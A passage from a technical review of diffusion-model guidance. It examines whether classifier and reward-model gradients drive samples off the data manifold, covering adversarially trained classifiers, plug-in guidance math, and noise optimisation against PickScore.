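If adversarial gradients make classifier guidance worse, a classifier that resists attacks should guide better. Kawar and colleagues tested this on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, training Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier architecture from scratch. They added noise at a random level to each training picture, then attacked the noisy picture with up to seven steps of projected gradient descent, keeping the perturbation's Euclidean length within 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as the classifier made a mistake, because full attacks on very noisy pictures can overwhelm a network early in training.

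They then guided Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional diffusion model with either the new classifier or the original one, and generated 50,000 images with each. For each classifier, they used the guidance scale that gave the best results.

| | No guidance | Ordinary noise-trained classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
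| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The ordinary classifier had already achieved 96% of the total reduction in FID, so most of the improvement measured by FID did not depend on fixing whatever was wrong with the classifier's gradient.

The difference in scale also explains part of the gain in precision. At a scale of 0.5, both classifiers had a precision of 0.77, with recall of 0.59 and 0.60. At a scale of 1, the ordinary classifier had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.53, compared with 0.82 and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one. At equal scale, the adversarially trained classifier therefore has a small advantage, and only when the guidance is fairly strong.

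The results on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. The best FID was 7.62 with the ordinary classifier and 7.58 with the adversarially trained one, compared with 7.67 without guidance. The gap between the classifiers grew steadily from 0.03 at the weakest guidance to 0.08 at the strongest. This trend is consistent with an exploitable gradient, which would do more damage as guidance gets stronger, but differences this small are weak evidence.

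Since FID depends on a classifier, Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare pictures. They generated 200 pairs, with one picture in each pair guided by the adversarially trained classifier and the other by the ordinary one. They used the same class and random seed for both pictures in a pair and asked, "Which image is more realistic, and more aligned to the description?" Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the adversarially trained classifier's picture, 32.4% favoured the ordinary classifier's and the rest expressed no preference. The adversarially trained classifier's picture got more votes in 61.5% of pairs, fewer in 31.5% and the same number in 7.0%.

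The survey is better evidence than FID that the gradient affects what people see. But it still used unequal guidance scales of 1 and 0.5. Stronger guidance usually makes individual pictures more typical of their class but reduces variety, and people comparing single pairs cannot detect that loss. The difference in scale may therefore explain some of the preference.

Kawar and colleagues suggest that the gain was modest partly because the ordinary classifier in their comparison had trained on noise at every level, which already gave it some protection. They cite earlier work in which training with Gaussian noise alone made a classifier's gradients easier for people to interpret, though less so than adversarial training.

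### Guidance by classifiers trained on clean pictures

Classifiers without that protection can fail much more visibly. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used plug-in guidance to steer an ImageNet diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird" with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained only on clean pictures. At every step they recorded the classifier's loss, which is low when the classifier assigns the requested class a high probability. For comparison, they also computed the loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds.

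The classifier loss swung up and down while the noise was high and then fell quickly. The guidance succeeded in one run and plainly failed in another, where the loss became low even though the picture did not show what the user had asked for. This is the adversarial pattern that Ho and Salimans had in mind. Shen and colleagues present these runs as examples, so the runs show that the failure happens but not how often.

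In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues used no diffusion model. They started from a random background and took 1,000 steps along a classifier's gradient towards "cock" or "goldfinch". The noise-trained classifier and an adversarially trained classifier both produced images that resembled the class, while ResNet-50 produced unrecognisable images. When they averaged ResNet-50's gradient over ten random alterations of the picture, such as shifts, resizing and colour changes, the bird's colour and shape began to appear. The network's weights had not changed, so its original gradient must have contained useful information under the meaningless detail. Shen and colleagues attribute the better gradients of noise-trained classifiers to a similar smoothing effect.

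The comparison covers two classes and relies on visual judgement. The noise-trained classifier also had an advantage besides its training, because Shen and colleagues lowered its noise-level input from step to step, which lets such a classifier form broad shapes before details. The experiment used no denoiser to pull the image back towards the data, so it shows what the gradients contain. Only the indigo bird runs show what happens when a diffusion sampler follows them.

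In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) controlled the training more tightly. They built a simple dataset in which each picture shows one of four kinds of sports ball on a white background. They then trained two classifiers with the same architecture and script, one on clean pictures and one on noisy pictures. They call the noise-trained classifier "robust", although neither classifier had adversarial training of the kind Kawar and colleagues used. The clean-trained classifier classified 99.2% of clean pictures correctly but only 26.7% of noisy ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The noise-trained classifier classified 64.1% of noisy pictures and more than 99% of clean ones correctly.

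Each classifier then guided a diffusion model that had no other information about the class. Vaeth and colleagues also tried two fixes. They gave the classifier the denoiser's estimate of the clean picture, as in plug-in guidance, and they used Adam, an optimisation method that steadies the direction of the gradients by keeping running averages of past ones.

| Guidance | Clean-trained: FID | Clean-trained: accuracy | Noise-trained: FID | Noise-trained: accuracy |
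|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the noisy sample | 126.5 | 15.6% | 26.6 | 96.9% |
| With Adam | 127.5 | 15.6% | 26.6 | 92.2% |
| With the clean estimate | 103.3 | 39.1% | 38.1 | 81.3% |
| With both | 24.3 | 85.9% | 34.5 | 78.1% |

Accuracy here is the share of finished pictures that the guiding classifier itself assigned to the requested class. If the sampler had exploited the clean-trained classifier, that classifier would have given the pictures high scores, but it assigned most of them to other classes. The guidance failed because the gradient carried almost no information. Its directions at successive steps were nearly at right angles, as random directions in a high-dimensional space would be, so the pushes largely cancelled out.

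The two repairs worked without retraining. The clean estimate gave the classifier an input closer to the pictures it was trained on, and Adam turned a weak but consistent signal into a steady direction. Adam alone did not help, because without the clean estimate there was no consistent signal to average. The combination worsened results for the noise-trained classifier, which already had a useful gradient. Each test used only 64 generated pictures, so the difference between an FID of 24.3 and one of 26.6 means little, but a difference of 100 is hard to attribute to chance. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) also reports that classifiers trained without noise lose much of their accuracy on noisy pictures and give unstable guidance.

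A classifier trained on clean images can fail as guidance in two ways. On noisy samples, its gradient may be close to random, so the score stays low. On estimates of the clean image, its gradient may raise the score without producing the requested content. Only the second failure is exploitation, but both occur because the classifier was not trained to provide gradients for guidance.

The second failure also occurs outside photographs. *DocVCE* (2025) describes a method for altering a document image until a classifier changes its decision, to show what the decision depended on. The paper reports that direct classifier guidance generally produces adversarial examples, and that it did so in preliminary experiments. To prevent this, the method compares the classifier's gradient, patch by patch, with the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores in classifier-free guidance.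 Where the angle between them is too large, it sets the classifier's gradient to zero. This uses the diffusion model to check which parts of the gradient correspond to the class as it appears in real data.

### Evidence that clean-trained classifiers can guide well

The strongest evidence against simply ruling out classifiers trained on clean images comes from *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025). Javid and colleagues guided a diffusion model on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, applying off-the-shelf ResNets to the denoiser's estimate of the clean image. Their baseline, an earlier method by Ma and colleagues, reached an FID of 2.37 with ResNet-50 and 2.19 with ResNet-101. Their best version reached an FID of 2.13, with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.60. For Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier,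 they list an FID of 2.97, a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.59. They describe Kawar and colleagues' improvement as minor.

The theory of the previous section makes this success somewhat surprising. The method allows separate temperatures τ₁ and τ₂ in the guidance term,

τ₁ f_y(x) − log Σⱼ exp(τ₂ fⱼ(x)),

where fⱼ is the logit for class j. Here a function g(x) added to every logit no longer cancels but leaves (τ₁ − τ₂) g(x), so whenever the temperatures differ, the guidance includes a gradient that training did not control at all. Good results are evidence that ordinary training does not, in practice, fill that freedom with anything very harmful.

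The FID still does not prove that the gradient is sound. The diffusion model in Javid and colleagues' algorithm takes the class as an input, so it would draw the right kind of object even if the classifier contributed nothing. In GradCheck, the classifier was the only source of information about the class. Javid and colleagues also differentiate with respect to the clean estimate, not the noisy sample, so their gradient does not pass through the denoiser as it does in the usual plug-in method. Ho and Salimans' objection is also especially strong here, because the guiding ResNets and the Inception network used to compute the FID are all ImageNet classifiers trained on clean pictures. A test with human raters or very different classifiers would show whether the better FID reflects better pictures.

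### From classifiers to reward models

Classifiers trained on clean images can have a severe defect when used for guidance. It ranges from a nearly random gradient to a low loss on a failed image, but a careful choice of input and a class-conditional diffusion model can limit it. Classifiers trained on noisy images have a milder form of the defect. They provide most of the measurable benefit of guidance, and adversarial training adds a little more. The precedent therefore supports a narrower claim than "classifier guidance produces adversarial examples".

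An argument that learned rewards are open to exploitation in the same way needs three premises:

1. A learned score has gradients that its training does not control in directions that lead away from the data.
2. A guided diffusion sampler follows those gradients far enough to raise the score without improving the content.
3. Reward models share the defect found in classifiers.

For classifiers, the first premise has good support in theory and in Shen and colleagues' accumulated gradients. The defect is a matter of degree, since noise training and adversarial training both reduce it. Its severity in a reward model should therefore depend on the inputs the model saw in training. Most reward models, like ResNet-50, are trained on images without added noise, because the people who provide the preference data compare finished pictures.

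The second premise does not follow from the first, because the denoiser pulls the sample back towards the data at every step and could remove the harmful part of the guidance before it accumulates. The failed indigo bird run shows that this protection is not always enough, but it doesn't show where the sample ended up. A picture without an indigo bird can still lie close to the data. For example, it could show another bird with patterns that the classifier associates with indigo birds.

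The third premise is the one that makes this an argument by analogy, and no experiment on classifiers can establish it. A reward model is also a neural network that somebody trained on pictures, which is a reason to expect similar gradients. But the two kinds of score behave differently under pressure. The gradient of a classifier's log-probability is

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇f_y(x) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇fⱼ(x),

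and as p(y | x) approaches 1, the sum approaches ∇f_y(x) and the gradient vanishes. Javid and colleagues found that the most confident quarter of their samples stayed near full confidence for most of the sampling process, so that the guidance faded early. They treat this as a flaw, but it also limits how hard the sampler can push on a classifier. A reward has no such ceiling unless its designer builds one in. If a reward model does share the defect, its gradient can keep pushing the sample after a classifier's would have died away, and the damage could be worse than the classifier experiments suggest.

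## Whether the sampler follows the gradient off the data

A bad gradient does harm only if the sampler follows it. Whether the sampler follows it depends on how strong the guidance is relative to the denoiser's pull towards the data, and on whether the guidance gradient is backpropagated through the denoiser to the noisy sample.

### A constant push against the denoiser

Guo and colleagues study the worst case for naive guidance. Their clean data lie in a flat subspace, and the reward is linear, r(x) = g·x, where the vector g is perpendicular to the subspace. Every real data point therefore has a reward of 0, and the gradient points directly off the data. Naive guidance adds b(t)g to the score at each step. According to their Proposition 1, if b(t) stays above a positive constant b₀, the average finished sample has an off-subspace component Cg, with C greater than e^(−5/2) b₀, or about 0.08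 b₀, so the average reward rises above 0.

This can happen, but it doesn't follow from the geometry alone. Write v = 1 − ᾱₜ for the variance of the noise. If x⊥ is the off-subspace part of the noisy sample, the guided score in those directions is

−x⊥ / v + b g,

which is zero at x⊥ = v b g. While v is large, the pull and the push balance far from the subspace. As v falls to zero, the balance point moves back into the subspace, however large the constant b is. The proof of Proposition 1 gets a lasting offset because it combines the noise schedule ᾱₜ = exp(−√t) with a reverse process that runs at the speed for a different schedule, ᾱₜ = exp(−t). That makes the pull too weak near the end. With matching speeds, the offset from a bounded push shrinks to zero, roughly in proportion to v log(1/v). It survives if the push grows as fast as 1/v.

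Pidstrigach (2022), in *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds*, proves that if the exact score is changed by a bounded amount, the sampler still ends on the data, though it may visit some parts too often and others too rarely. In one example with data spread evenly around a circle, Pidstrigach added the vector (0, −1) to the exact score, which is the same as naive guidance with a linear reward, and also started the sampler from a badly chosen distribution. The samples still ended on the circle, but they crowded into one part of it.

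Pidstrigach repeated the test on CIFAR-10, using the exact score for the 50,000 training images alone. Adding 1 to every coordinate of the score produced mostly white pictures, and subtracting 1 produced mostly black ones. Each was nearly identical to a training image, so changing the score affected which training images the sampler produced but did not move it off the data.

The pull also persists despite large errors in the denoiser. For data on a smooth, curved manifold, Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* that the standard random sampler converges to the manifold as long as the error in the score is always less than half as long as the score. This means the error in the clean estimate must be less than half the distance from the noisy sample to the true posterior mean. For a sampler that takes finite steps, each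 shorter than the last by a fixed ratio, any relative error below 100% is small enough. A guidance term counts as an error in the score, so the theorem covers guidance that is weak compared with the score everywhere.

Real samplers can break these conditions. *RadAG* (2026) describes a common form of reward guidance in which each step moves the sample as the unguided model would and then adds λₜ times the reward gradient. In the last step, the unguided part gives the denoiser's clean estimate, and whatever the gradient adds to it stays in the image because no later step can remove it. If the gradient were naive, this would include its off-manifold part. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance is less prone to this because it multiplies the gradient by the step's covariance, which becomes small at the end of sampling.

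Strong guidance earlier in the run can also carry the sample into a region of low probability, which the denoiser rarely saw in training. The pretrained model is inaccurate there and no longer reliably pulls the sample back to the data. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, describe this as a frequent failure of approximate guidance.

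### Taking the gradient through the denoiser

Plug-in guidance changes the push itself. It adds λ Dₜᵀ∇r(x̂₀), where x̂₀ is the clean estimate and Dₜ is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to xₜ. For an exact denoiser, Dₜ has a simple form. Bayes' rule gives

p(x₀ | xₜ) ∝ p(x₀) exp( −‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ x₀‖² / (2(1 − ᾱₜ)) ).

Expand the square. The term ‖xₜ‖² does not involve x₀, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. That leaves

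p(x₀ | xₜ) ∝ w(x₀) exp(c xₜ·x₀), with c = √ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ),

where w(x₀) collects everything that does not depend on xₜ. The posterior mean is the integral of x₀ w(x₀) exp(c xₜ·x₀) divided by the integral of w(x₀) exp(c xₜ·x₀). Differentiating this ratio with respect to xₜ gives

Dₜ = c ( E[x₀x₀ᵀ | xₜ] − E[x₀ | xₜ] E[x₀ | xₜ]ᵀ ) = c Cov(x₀ | xₜ).

The vector that plug-in guidance adds to the score is therefore

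λ c Cov(x₀ | xₜ) ∇r(x̂₀).

The covariance measures how the clean samples compatible with xₜ differ from one another. If they do not differ along some direction, the matrix removes the reward gradient along it, however large that gradient is. When the data lie in a flat subspace, the differences between clean samples also lie in it, and so does the plug-in gradient. Theorem 1 of Guo and colleagues proves this for any distribution of data within the subspace. In their worst case for naive guidance, the plug-in gradient is zero.

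They tested the effect of the matrix Dₜ with a learned denoiser of 14.8 million weights, on 16-dimensional data placed in a 64-dimensional space. One version of the guidance included Dₜ and the other left it out, but both used the denoiser's estimate to set its strength. Samples generated without Dₜ had a substantially larger component outside the data's subspace.

Real photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so for them the filter is a matter of degree. Suppose that the data have a Gaussian distribution with variance s² along some direction, independent of the others. Plug-in guidance then multiplies the reward gradient in that direction by

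√ᾱₜ s² / (1 − ᾱₜ + ᾱₜ s²).

At ᾱₜ = 0.5, this factor is 0.71 for s = 1 and 0.014 for s = 0.1. Once the noise variance falls well below s², the factor is close to 1 and the gradient passes almost unchanged. The filter can therefore remove a network's leftover sensitivity to directions in which the data never vary, but not its sensitivity to faint patterns that occur in real pictures, which are the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues found in classifiers.

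A sample can also stay in the subspace and still be far from the data. Guo and colleagues analyse repeated rounds of plug-in guidance with a linear model of the score. The average sample approaches the point in the subspace that maximises the reward minus a penalty for distance from the data's mean, and the penalty is heavier in directions where the data vary less. When they also fine-tune the diffusion model on its own guided samples, the penalty fades and the samples move towards the highest reward in the subspace. In their simulation, the samples leave the region of the training data.

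### Off-manifold steps and off-manifold readings

Guidance can go off the data manifold in two ways. An off-manifold step moves the sample away from the data, and an off-manifold reading evaluates the reward model or its gradient at an input unlike the data. Naive guidance can do both. If the denoiser is exact and the manifold is flat, plug-in guidance avoids off-manifold steps. Its readings can still be off-manifold, because the denoiser outputs an average of plausible images, which may not itself be plausible.

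A small example separates the two. Let the clean data be the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), equally likely, and let the reward model be

r(x) = (1 + x₁)/2 − 3x₁(1 − x₁²) + 10x₂.

The first term is the true quality, which is 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (−1, 0). The second term is zero at both data points, and the third is zero wherever x₂ = 0. The reward model is therefore correct on all real data, and no test on real data could reveal a fault. Its gradient is

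∇r(x) = (−2.5 + 9x₁², 10).

Suppose ᾱₜ = 0.5, λ = 1 and the noisy sample is xₜ = (0, 0). Naive guidance adds the gradient at that point, (−2.5, 10). About 94% of the gradient's squared length comes from its component perpendicular to the line the data lie on. The rest comes from its component along the line, which points towards the worse data point.

The point xₜ is equally far from the two data points, so each is equally probable. The posterior mean is (0, 0), and the covariance is 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second. The constant c is √0.5 / 0.5, or about 1.41, so plug-in guidance adds about (−3.54, 0). This no longer pushes the sample off the line, but it pushes the sample towards the worse point more strongly than before.

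| Guidance at xₜ = (0, 0) | Vector added to the score | Leaves the data line? | Reads the reward at an input unlike the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | (−2.5, 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Plug-in | (−3.54, 0) | No | Yes |
| Plug-in with Dₜ replaced by the identity matrix | (−2.5, 10) | Yes | Yes |

The reward model has no training data at (0, 0), so its slope there is arbitrary. The exact guidance term depends only on the rewards at the two real data points and would push the sample towards the one with the higher reward.

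On the data line, the reward peaks at about 1.38 at x₁ = −0.53, which is higher than the reward of either data point. The clean estimate reaches that peak when the worse point, (−1, 0), has a probability of 76%. A sampler that follows the plug-in gradient can therefore raise the reward of its estimate by making the worse point more likely. But once the noise is gone, an exact denoiser leaves the sample at one of the two data points, where the reward is correct. A sample that ends at (−1, 0) gets a final reward of 0.

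The reward model's score for an off-manifold input can misdirect the guidance without the finished sample being overrated. A finished sample is overrated only if it lies off the data manifold or the reward model is wrong about ordinary samples. Rewards recorded only during sampling are not enough to distinguish these cases from a misleading clean estimate.

The readings are least reliable early in the run, when many pictures are still possible. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns fine-tuning, reports that the denoiser's one-step estimate is often inaccurate at high noise. Its method adds known noise to an existing clean image, so it can reconstruct an accurate estimate for the reward model. Ordinary guidance can't do this because it has no clean image to start from.

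*Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025) gives an example from chemistry, where reward models often overestimate the reward of inputs outside the data. Without a correction, guided sampling produced molecules with inflated predicted rewards. Many were unrealistic and scored much lower on standard measures of drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Because the finished molecules were unrealistic, the samples had probably left the data, and misleading estimates during sampling are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

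### Where the protection of plug-in guidance weakens

Some methods leave out the matrix Dₜ to avoid backpropagating through the denoiser. *RadAG* mentions recent methods that replace it with the identity matrix or approximate it with finite differences. Yu and colleagues describe the same shortcut in flow models, where developers often replace the covariance with a single number. Multiplying by a single number changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so it doesn't filter anything out. In the two-point example, using the identity matrix restores the full push of 10 off the data line.

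Omitting the filter does not always have a visible effect. Javid and colleagues also omitted it and still reached a very good FID, but the denoiser in their sampler was also pulling samples toward the data.

A learned denoiser is another source of leakage. Training fits the denoiser's output, while plug-in guidance uses its derivatives, which can be less accurate. If the reward gradient has a large off-manifold component, even a small error in Dₜ lets some of it through. In the two-point example, if the entry of Dₜ for the second coordinate were 0.05 instead of 0, the guidance would push the sample off the line with a strength of 0.5.

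Pidstrigach's theorem offers limited reassurance here. A denoiser whose score stayed within a bounded distance of the exact score for the training images would only reproduce those images. Pidstrigach measured this distance for a trained CIFAR-10 model and found that it grew explosively near the end of sampling, as it must for the model to produce new pictures. Nobody knows the exact score for all possible photographs, so nobody can check directly whether a trained model's score stays within a bounded distance of it. *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?* (2025) finds that, in a wide class of generative models, learning errors tend to shift samples along the data rather than away from them. However, its analysis concerns infinitesimal errors, and strong guidance is a large change.

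Curvature weakens the filter too. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, and the noise is low enough that the plausible clean samples form a short arc with an angular spread of 0.1 radians. Their variance is about 0.01 along the circle and about 0.00005 at right angles to it, so the filter shrinks the outward part of the reward gradient 200 times as much as the part along the circle. But when xₜ is at the centre of the circle, every point on the circle is equally plausible. The covariance is then the same in all directions within the plane, and the filter removes nothing there.

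The centre of the circle is also difficult for the sampler. It belongs to the cut locus, the set of points that have more than one nearest point on the manifold. Alieva and colleagues identify the neighbourhood of the cut locus as a potential bottleneck for convergence. They expect real samplers to pass near it, because the score at high noise pulls every sample towards the average of the data. The noisy sample in the two-point example is in this position. Guidance has great influence there because the denoiser weights the alternatives equally, and the clean estimate is furthest from any real data point.

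Even a correctly filtered gradient can take a sample off a curved manifold if the guidance scale is large. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CFG++*, make this argument about classifier-free guidance. In terms of clean estimates, it computes

x̂ = x̂_u + ω (x̂_c − x̂_u),

where x̂_u is the estimate without the text prompt, x̂_c is the estimate with it and ω is the guidance scale. A scale between 0 and 1 gives a point between the two estimates. A larger scale continues the line beyond x̂_c. If the two estimates are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), both on the unit circle, then ω = 5 gives (0, 3), which is 2 units outside the circle. Chung and colleagues put the usual range for text-to-image models at 5 to 30.

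Chung et al. observe sudden changes and intense colour saturation early in sampling when classifier-free guidance uses a large scale. Their alternative, CFG++, keeps the scale between 0 and 1 and uses the noise predicted without the prompt when it adds noise back for the next step. Sampling then proceeds more smoothly and produces better images. The improvement fits their geometric explanation, that large scales push samples off the data manifold, but it doesn't rule out others, because changing the noise step also changes the distribution the method samples from.

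Guidance is harder with several rewards. Yu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of plug-in guidance. The bound grows with the number of rewards, the angles between their gradients, the curvature of exp(r) and the uncertainty about the clean sample. In their robot manipulation tests, a method that corrects the guidance where gradients conflict raised the success rate from 9% to 61%. Conflicting gradients alone cannot move a sample off a flat manifold if the filter is exact, because a sum of vectors in a subspace stays in the subspace. The drift that Yu and colleagues describe must therefore come from the manifold's curvature, simplified covariances or an imperfect pretrained model, and conflicting rewards increase their effect.

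### The diffusion model as a filter of perturbations

The most serious objection to the second premise is that a diffusion model removes adversarial perturbations by itself. The derivation above shows how it could, because a small change δ to the noisy sample changes the clean estimate by Dₜδ. The matrix that filters the reward gradient therefore also filters changes already in the sample. If δ points in a direction in which the data do not vary, an exact denoiser ignores it. Adversarial purification uses this property by adding noise to an attacked image and denoising it before giving it to a classifier.

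In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate pictures that maximise a classifier's output. They report that the diffusion model was a strong prior for meaningful changes rather than adversarial ones. However, they backpropagated through the entire sampler to adjust the initial noise and the encoded text for each step, rather than adding a gradient to each sampling step.

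In one test, they altered photographs until a classifier assigned them to a different class. They compared the results with those of an earlier diffusion method that, unlike theirs, relied on an adversarially robust classifier. Participants in a user study judged 76.0% of the new method's pictures realistic, compared with 40.4% of the earlier method's, and saw meaningful features of the target class in 81.3%, compared with 63.7%. A classifier without adversarial training can evidently guide a diffusion model to recognisable changes.

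DiG-IN had other safeguards besides the diffusion model. Augustin and colleagues found that averaging the classifier's loss over random crops of the picture with Gaussian noise added helped prevent adversarial examples. Shen and colleagues had improved ResNet-50's gradient in a similar way without any diffusion model. The text prompt also helped, because it contained the name of the target class from the start of the search. Every picture that DiG-IN can produce comes from an ordinary sampling run, given some noise and some text. Reward guidance changes the sample during the run, so it can reach pictures that no choice of noise and text would produce.

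The restriction lowers the score the search can reach. In another test, Augustin and colleagues maximised the activity of a single neuron in a classifier and compared their pictures with those from an earlier attack that altered the image directly. The attack produced higher activations, but mostly through artificial patterns. DiG-IN produced realistic pictures that showed what the neuron responded to, such as the sand around a fiddler crab. This is good evidence that a diffusion model can block some ways of raising a score.

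Guidance can still exploit some of a classifier's errors when the sampler produces realistic pictures. Augustin and colleagues searched for pictures that a CLIP-based classifier assigned to a class with high confidence while a second classifier did not. They found a spoon on a wooden table that CLIP classified as a "wooden spoon", and the words "space bar" in front of a starry background that it classified as the key on a keyboard. These pictures look realistic, and similar real images from the web caused the same errors. In another example, changing the surface of the water was enough to make a classifier report a great white shark in a picture of a fireboat with no shark.

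A filter for perturbations cannot correct such errors, because the pictures contain nothing that the diffusion model would remove. The searches were designed to find mistakes, so they do not show how often ordinary guidance would produce them. But they make it more plausible that Shen and colleagues' failed indigo bird run ended in a realistic picture that the classifier misclassified. Distinguishing this from an adversarial pattern that an imperfect filter failed to remove would require measuring how far the finished picture is from real ones and checking whether other classifiers make the same mistake.

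## Evidence that learned rewards are exploited in the same way

Only experiments on reward models can test the third premise, that these models share the defect found in classifiers. Two of the rewards in those experiments, PickScore and the Aesthetic Score, build on CLIP. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes PickScore as a CLIP network fine-tuned on people's choices between generated pictures. The Aesthetic Score is a small network that takes CLIP's output and predicts how beautiful a picture is.

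### What would count as evidence

The first sign of exploitation is that the reward rises but ratings from people, or scores from reward models that the sampler did not use, do not. The reward model's errors on ordinary images also produce this pattern, so it does not reveal the cause. Agreement between reward models can also be misleading, because those built on CLIP may share its errors.

Blurring or resizing the finished picture, or adding a little noise, and then scoring it again gives more evidence about the cause of the gain. If the gain vanishes, it probably came from a fine pattern. For example, replacing each 2 × 2 block with its average removes a checkerboard that adds a small amount to every other pixel and subtracts it from the rest, but leaves a uniform shift towards blue unchanged. Crawford and colleagues found that the adversarial examples peculiar to one network were fragile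 in this way and that ordinary ones mostly were not, so a gain that survives blurring could still be adversarial.

Another test is to smooth the reward's gradient and see whether the exploitation stops. Averaging a ripple sin(mx) over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by exp(−m²σ²/2). For m = 100 and σ = 0.05, that leaves less than a hundred-thousandth of the ripple. But smoothing doesn't change the slope of a linear function. The logit x₁ + 10·x₂ from the earlier example keeps its gradient of (1, 10) under any amount of smoothing, so this test can miss a steady slope that leads off the data.

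The most direct test compares gradient ascent with a search that uses no gradient, since such a search is unlikely to find patterns that only a gradient would find. If the search reaches the same reward without damaging the pictures, the gradient probably caused the damage. The rewards have to be equal, because a search that stops at a lower reward may produce better pictures just by optimising less.

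### Noise optimisation against PickScore

Direct noise optimisation (DNO), which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the noise that a sampler starts from. A deterministic sampler turns the starting noise z into a picture Ψ(z). DNO computes the gradient of the reward r(Ψ(z)) with respect to z by backpropagating through the whole sampling run, moves z in that direction and generates the picture again. It keeps the diffusion model's weights frozen and, unlike guidance, adds no gradient to the individual sampling steps.

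Ye and colleagues used DNO to optimise pictures from SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, against the reward model PickScore. They show how four pictures changed during the optimisation, and one picture's score rose from 21.81 to 25.07 in 30 steps. If these figures are on PickScore's training scale, PickScore predicts that people would prefer the final picture to the original 96% of the time. But Ye and colleagues saw unnatural noise in finely textured regions, and it grew as the optimisation went on. They describe such pictures as adversarial examples against the reward model.

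Their own theory makes this result less obvious. If J is the matrix of derivatives of Ψ, the gradient with respect to the noise is Jᵀ∇r, and a small step along it changes the picture by a multiple of JJᵀ∇r. For Gaussian data with variance s² in some direction, an exact deterministic sampler multiplies the noise in that direction by s, so JJᵀ multiplies the reward gradient by s². DNO therefore weakens the gradient in directions where the data vary little, much as plug-in guidance does.

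Ye and colleagues derive a matching rule for spatial frequencies, in which a change to the initial noise at frequency ω affects the result in proportion to ‖ω‖^(−β/2). Here β describes how quickly the data's power falls with frequency, and they measured it at about 1.29 for SDXL's latents. At eight times the frequency, a change to the noise therefore has about 26% of the effect, and a gradient step moves the latent only 7% as far for an equally steep reward. They confirmed the steady decline by adding perturbations of equal size in eight frequency bands and averaging the results over 100 prompts.

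High-frequency patterns could still appear if PickScore's gradient is much steeper at high frequencies. Ye and colleagues favour this explanation and call existing reward models hypersensitive to such features. Alternatively, DNO may have pushed z so far from typical Gaussian noise that the denoiser no longer works properly. Plotting the reward gradient by frequency or rescoring the pictures after a slight blur would help to decide between these explanations, but Ye and colleagues report neither test.

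Their alternative to DNO, Spectral Evolution Search, uses no gradient. It splits the noise into coarse and fine components with a wavelet transform, fixes the fine components and searches over the coarse ones, which cuts the number of dimensions 256-fold. Each round generates ten complete pictures, scores them and shifts the search towards the noise that produced the best five. With 200 pictures per prompt, the average PickScore on SDXL rose from 21.16 to 23.97. The pictures also scored well on reward models the search had not used, generally better than pictures from other gradient-free methods.

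This comparison is between pictures with different reward gains. DNO raised the average score of its four pictures by 3.4 points in 30 steps, from 22.7 to 26.0, while the gradient-free search gained 2.8 points on a different set of prompts. After ten steps DNO had gained about 2.5 points, which is closer to the search's gain, so its pictures from that step would make a fairer comparison. Ye and colleagues left DNO out of their main experiments because its picture quality was unstable.

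They attribute the absence of noise patterns to optimizing only the coarse components. But best-of-N, which draws fresh noise at every frequency, reached 23.77 with the same 200 pictures. They did not test gradient ascent on the coarse components alone. If that produced clean pictures with a high reward, the fine components would be the cause of the exploitation, and if it led to some other exploit, the gradient would be.

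One of their ablations bears on how hard the fine exploits are to find. When the gradient-free search could change only the fine (high-frequency) components, the Aesthetic Score reached 5.84, compared with 6.49 for the coarse components and 5.22 with no search. The smaller gain from the fine components would be expected if exploits there were rare directions that are easy to find with a gradient, but the weak influence of fine noise on the picture would produce the same result.

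DNO's noisy pictures also seem to conflict with the realistic ones that Augustin and colleagues got by backpropagating through a whole sampler. The difference could come from Augustin and colleagues' smoothing of the classifier's gradient, as we would expect from the adversarial account, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of smoothing.

### Small changes to the noise, large changes to the picture

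DNO includes a penalty that keeps the optimised noise statistically similar to Gaussian noise. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that no such penalty can be enough. Its Proposition 1 states that closeness in noise space does not imply closeness of the resulting image distributions. For example, suppose the data lie at +1 and −1, and a sampler maps positive noise to +1 and negative noise to −1. Moving the noise z from −0.01 to 0.01 then changes the output by 2, the largest change possible.

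Both results in this example are perfect samples of the data. The proposition therefore explains how optimisation can replace one picture with a very different one that no longer matches the prompt, but it does not show that the new picture lies off the data manifold.

MIRA penalises changes in the distribution of pictures instead of changes in the noise. The ideal penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of pictures generated from the optimised noise and from the original noise. Nobody can compute this for a real image model, so Zhai and colleagues estimate it from the diffusion model's scores along the sampling path.

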